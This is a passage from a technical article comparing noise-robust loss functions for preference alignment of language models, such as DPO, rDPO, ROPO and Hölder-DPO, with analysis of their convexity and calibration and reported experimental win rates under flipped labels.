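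The linear term creates a problem when each pair has only one label. As the margin grows, DPO's loss on that label approaches zero, but rDPO's goes to −∞. In the earlier example of a unanimous pair, the margin reached 6.9 after 1,000 units of time under the logistic loss, but it would reach about 334 under rDPO with ε = 0.2. The correction works by averaging over many similar pairs, so a model that can fit each pair separately gets no benefit from it.

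An older variant, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses a plus sign instead, so its loss is (1 − ε)φ(m) + εφ(−m). This stops margins from growing without limit, but it changes the expected loss just as flipping the labels a second time would. A true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.77 in the data and 0.66 in the model.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues mention one more loss, which applies log loss to the predicted probability of the flipped label:

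−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)).

They set this loss aside because its expected value differs from DPO's loss. Its minimum is still in the right place, because with many labels per pair the best prediction satisfies ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m) = η_ε, which means σ(m) = η. The loss never exceeds −log ε, so it is not convex, and its slope at a margin of −5 is only 0.020 for ε = 0.2. Ordinary log loss therefore becomes non-convex once the model includes label flips. A label that contradicts a confident prediction has little effect, because it has probably been flipped.

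### Losses that flatten without a known flip rate

ROPO adds α times the absolute error with a sigmoid to DPO's loss and rescales the sum. The slope of this loss peaks at a moderately negative margin. As the margin becomes more negative, the slope falls, but only to 4α/(1 + α)² of its peak, which is 89 per cent for α = 2. ROPO also alternates training with filtering that drops the pairs with the largest losses. Any decreasing loss ranks pairs the same way, by margin, so the choice of loss affects which pairs are dropped only through the margins the model has learned.

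Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want the influence of a flipped pair to vanish entirely as the model becomes more certain that its label is wrong. Statisticians call this property redescending. Their method, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ),

where γ is now a setting that controls how quickly the influence fades. With γ = 1 this is (1 − σ(m))² − 1, which is squared error with a sigmoid apart from a constant. With the default, γ = 2, it is 2σ(m)³ − 3σ(m)². The values of this loss at m and −m always add up to −1, so it is symmetric and its implied link is 1/2. Fujisawa and colleagues interpret σ(m) after training as the likelihood of a clean label, but with the default setting it is not a calibrated probability.

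With γ above 2, the implied link decreases as the margin grows, when it should increase. At γ = 4, training pushes a 70–30 pair with a margin below −0.42 further towards the minority's answer. This problem comes from an approximation that Fujisawa and colleagues describe as coarse. The second term of their formula includes the probability of the recorded label but leaves out the probability of the opposite label. Including both would turn the default loss into 3(1 − σ(m))² − 1, which is strictly proper.

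The robustness theorem for Hölder-DPO assumes that the true model gives flipped labels a probability near zero. This assumption fits obvious errors better than close judgments. If people split 60–40, a label flipped from the majority's choice still has a probability of 0.4, where the loss is steep. Nishimori and colleagues point out that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar answers than clearly different ones.

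According to the formula Fujisawa and colleagues give, Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), minimises −β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)), where β′ is a setting. For β′ = 1, this has the same minimisers as the average of 1 − σ(m), which is absolute error with a sigmoid. The slope on a single flipped pair in a large dataset therefore also vanishes as its margin falls, although Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among earlier methods and state that no earlier method is redescending.

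The table compares these losses at a flip rate of 20 per cent. The last column gives the sigmoid of the best margin when the true probability is 0.95 and each pair has many labels.

| Method | Convex in the margin? | Slope at 0 | Slope at −5 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.77 |
| cDPO | Yes | 0.30 | 0.793 | 0.66 |
| rDPO | Yes | 0.83 | 1.327 | 0.95 |
| Log loss on the flipped label | No | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.95 |
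| ROPO's loss, α = 2 | No | 0.89 | 0.895 | 0.88 |
| Squared error with a sigmoid | No | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.77 |
| SymPO, 1 − σ(m) | No | 0.25 | 0.007 | Approaches 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | No | 0.38 | 0.0003 | Approaches 1 |

### What the experiments found

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with larger digits assigned higher rewards. They flipped some of the labels and measured how often the models identified the larger digit in new pairs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

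| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged (symmetric, convex) | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp (symmetric, non-convex) | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| 1 − σ(v) (symmetric, non-convex) | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The ramp loss is a straight line that levels off at both ends. The two non-convex losses did best at every flip rate. Accuracy fell least with the unhinged loss, but only because it started much lower.

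They then trained Llama-3.2 3B, a small language model, for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answers against a reference answer. The table gives win rates in per cent on UltraFeedback.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
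| ROPO's loss alone | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, 1 − σ(m) | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

SymPO's lead over DPO grew from 3.0 points with no added flips to 5.2 points with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. On the other dataset, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, it grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points. More than half of the lead at 40 per cent was therefore present without added noise. Errors in the original labels may explain that part, but so could a difference in how strongly the losses hold the model near its reference. A smooth symmetric loss has no curvature at zero, so at the start of training it lacks the squared term that holds a DPO model there. Nishimori and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method, and tuning β separately might narrow the gap. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied the generated answers, not the training.

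The convex correction, rDPO, did no better than DPO on noisy labels even when given the true flip rate, although Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had found it more robust in their own experiments. The problem with single labels may partly explain this result.

Liang and colleagues report that the full ROPO method's win rate fell by at most 4 per cent when 40 per cent of the preference labels were artificially flipped. The method combines the loss with filtering and newly sampled answers, so this result doesn't show how much the loss contributes on its own.

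Fujisawa and colleagues tested larger models on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40 per cent of labels flipped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 63.1 per cent for Hölder-DPO, 60.6 for Dr. DPO, 58.0 for DPO and 57.4 for rDPO. The methods ranked in the same order with a 12-billion-parameter model.

One of their smaller experiments separates the effect of non-convexity from that of symmetry. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped, after removing pairs with nearly equal rewards. The average reward was 0.898 with γ = 1 (strictly proper), 0.942 with γ = 2 (symmetric) and highest, at 0.956, with γ = 6. The strictly proper loss was also non-convex, so non-convexity alone was not enough to get the best result. Removing nearly equal pairs favours the symmetric loss, which treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one.

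Hölder-DPO can also filter out pairs that seem mislabelled. Fujisawa and colleagues used it to estimate that about 25 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong. This estimate is rough, since in the film-review experiment, where the true share was 40 per cent, the method's estimates ranged from 24 to 44 per cent depending on γ. Many of the pairs it removed from Anthropic's dataset involved harmful requests for which both answers gave information, so some were probably hard to judge rather than mislabelled. Removing the suspect pairs still improved every method they tried, and DPO trained on the filtered data outperformed Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset.
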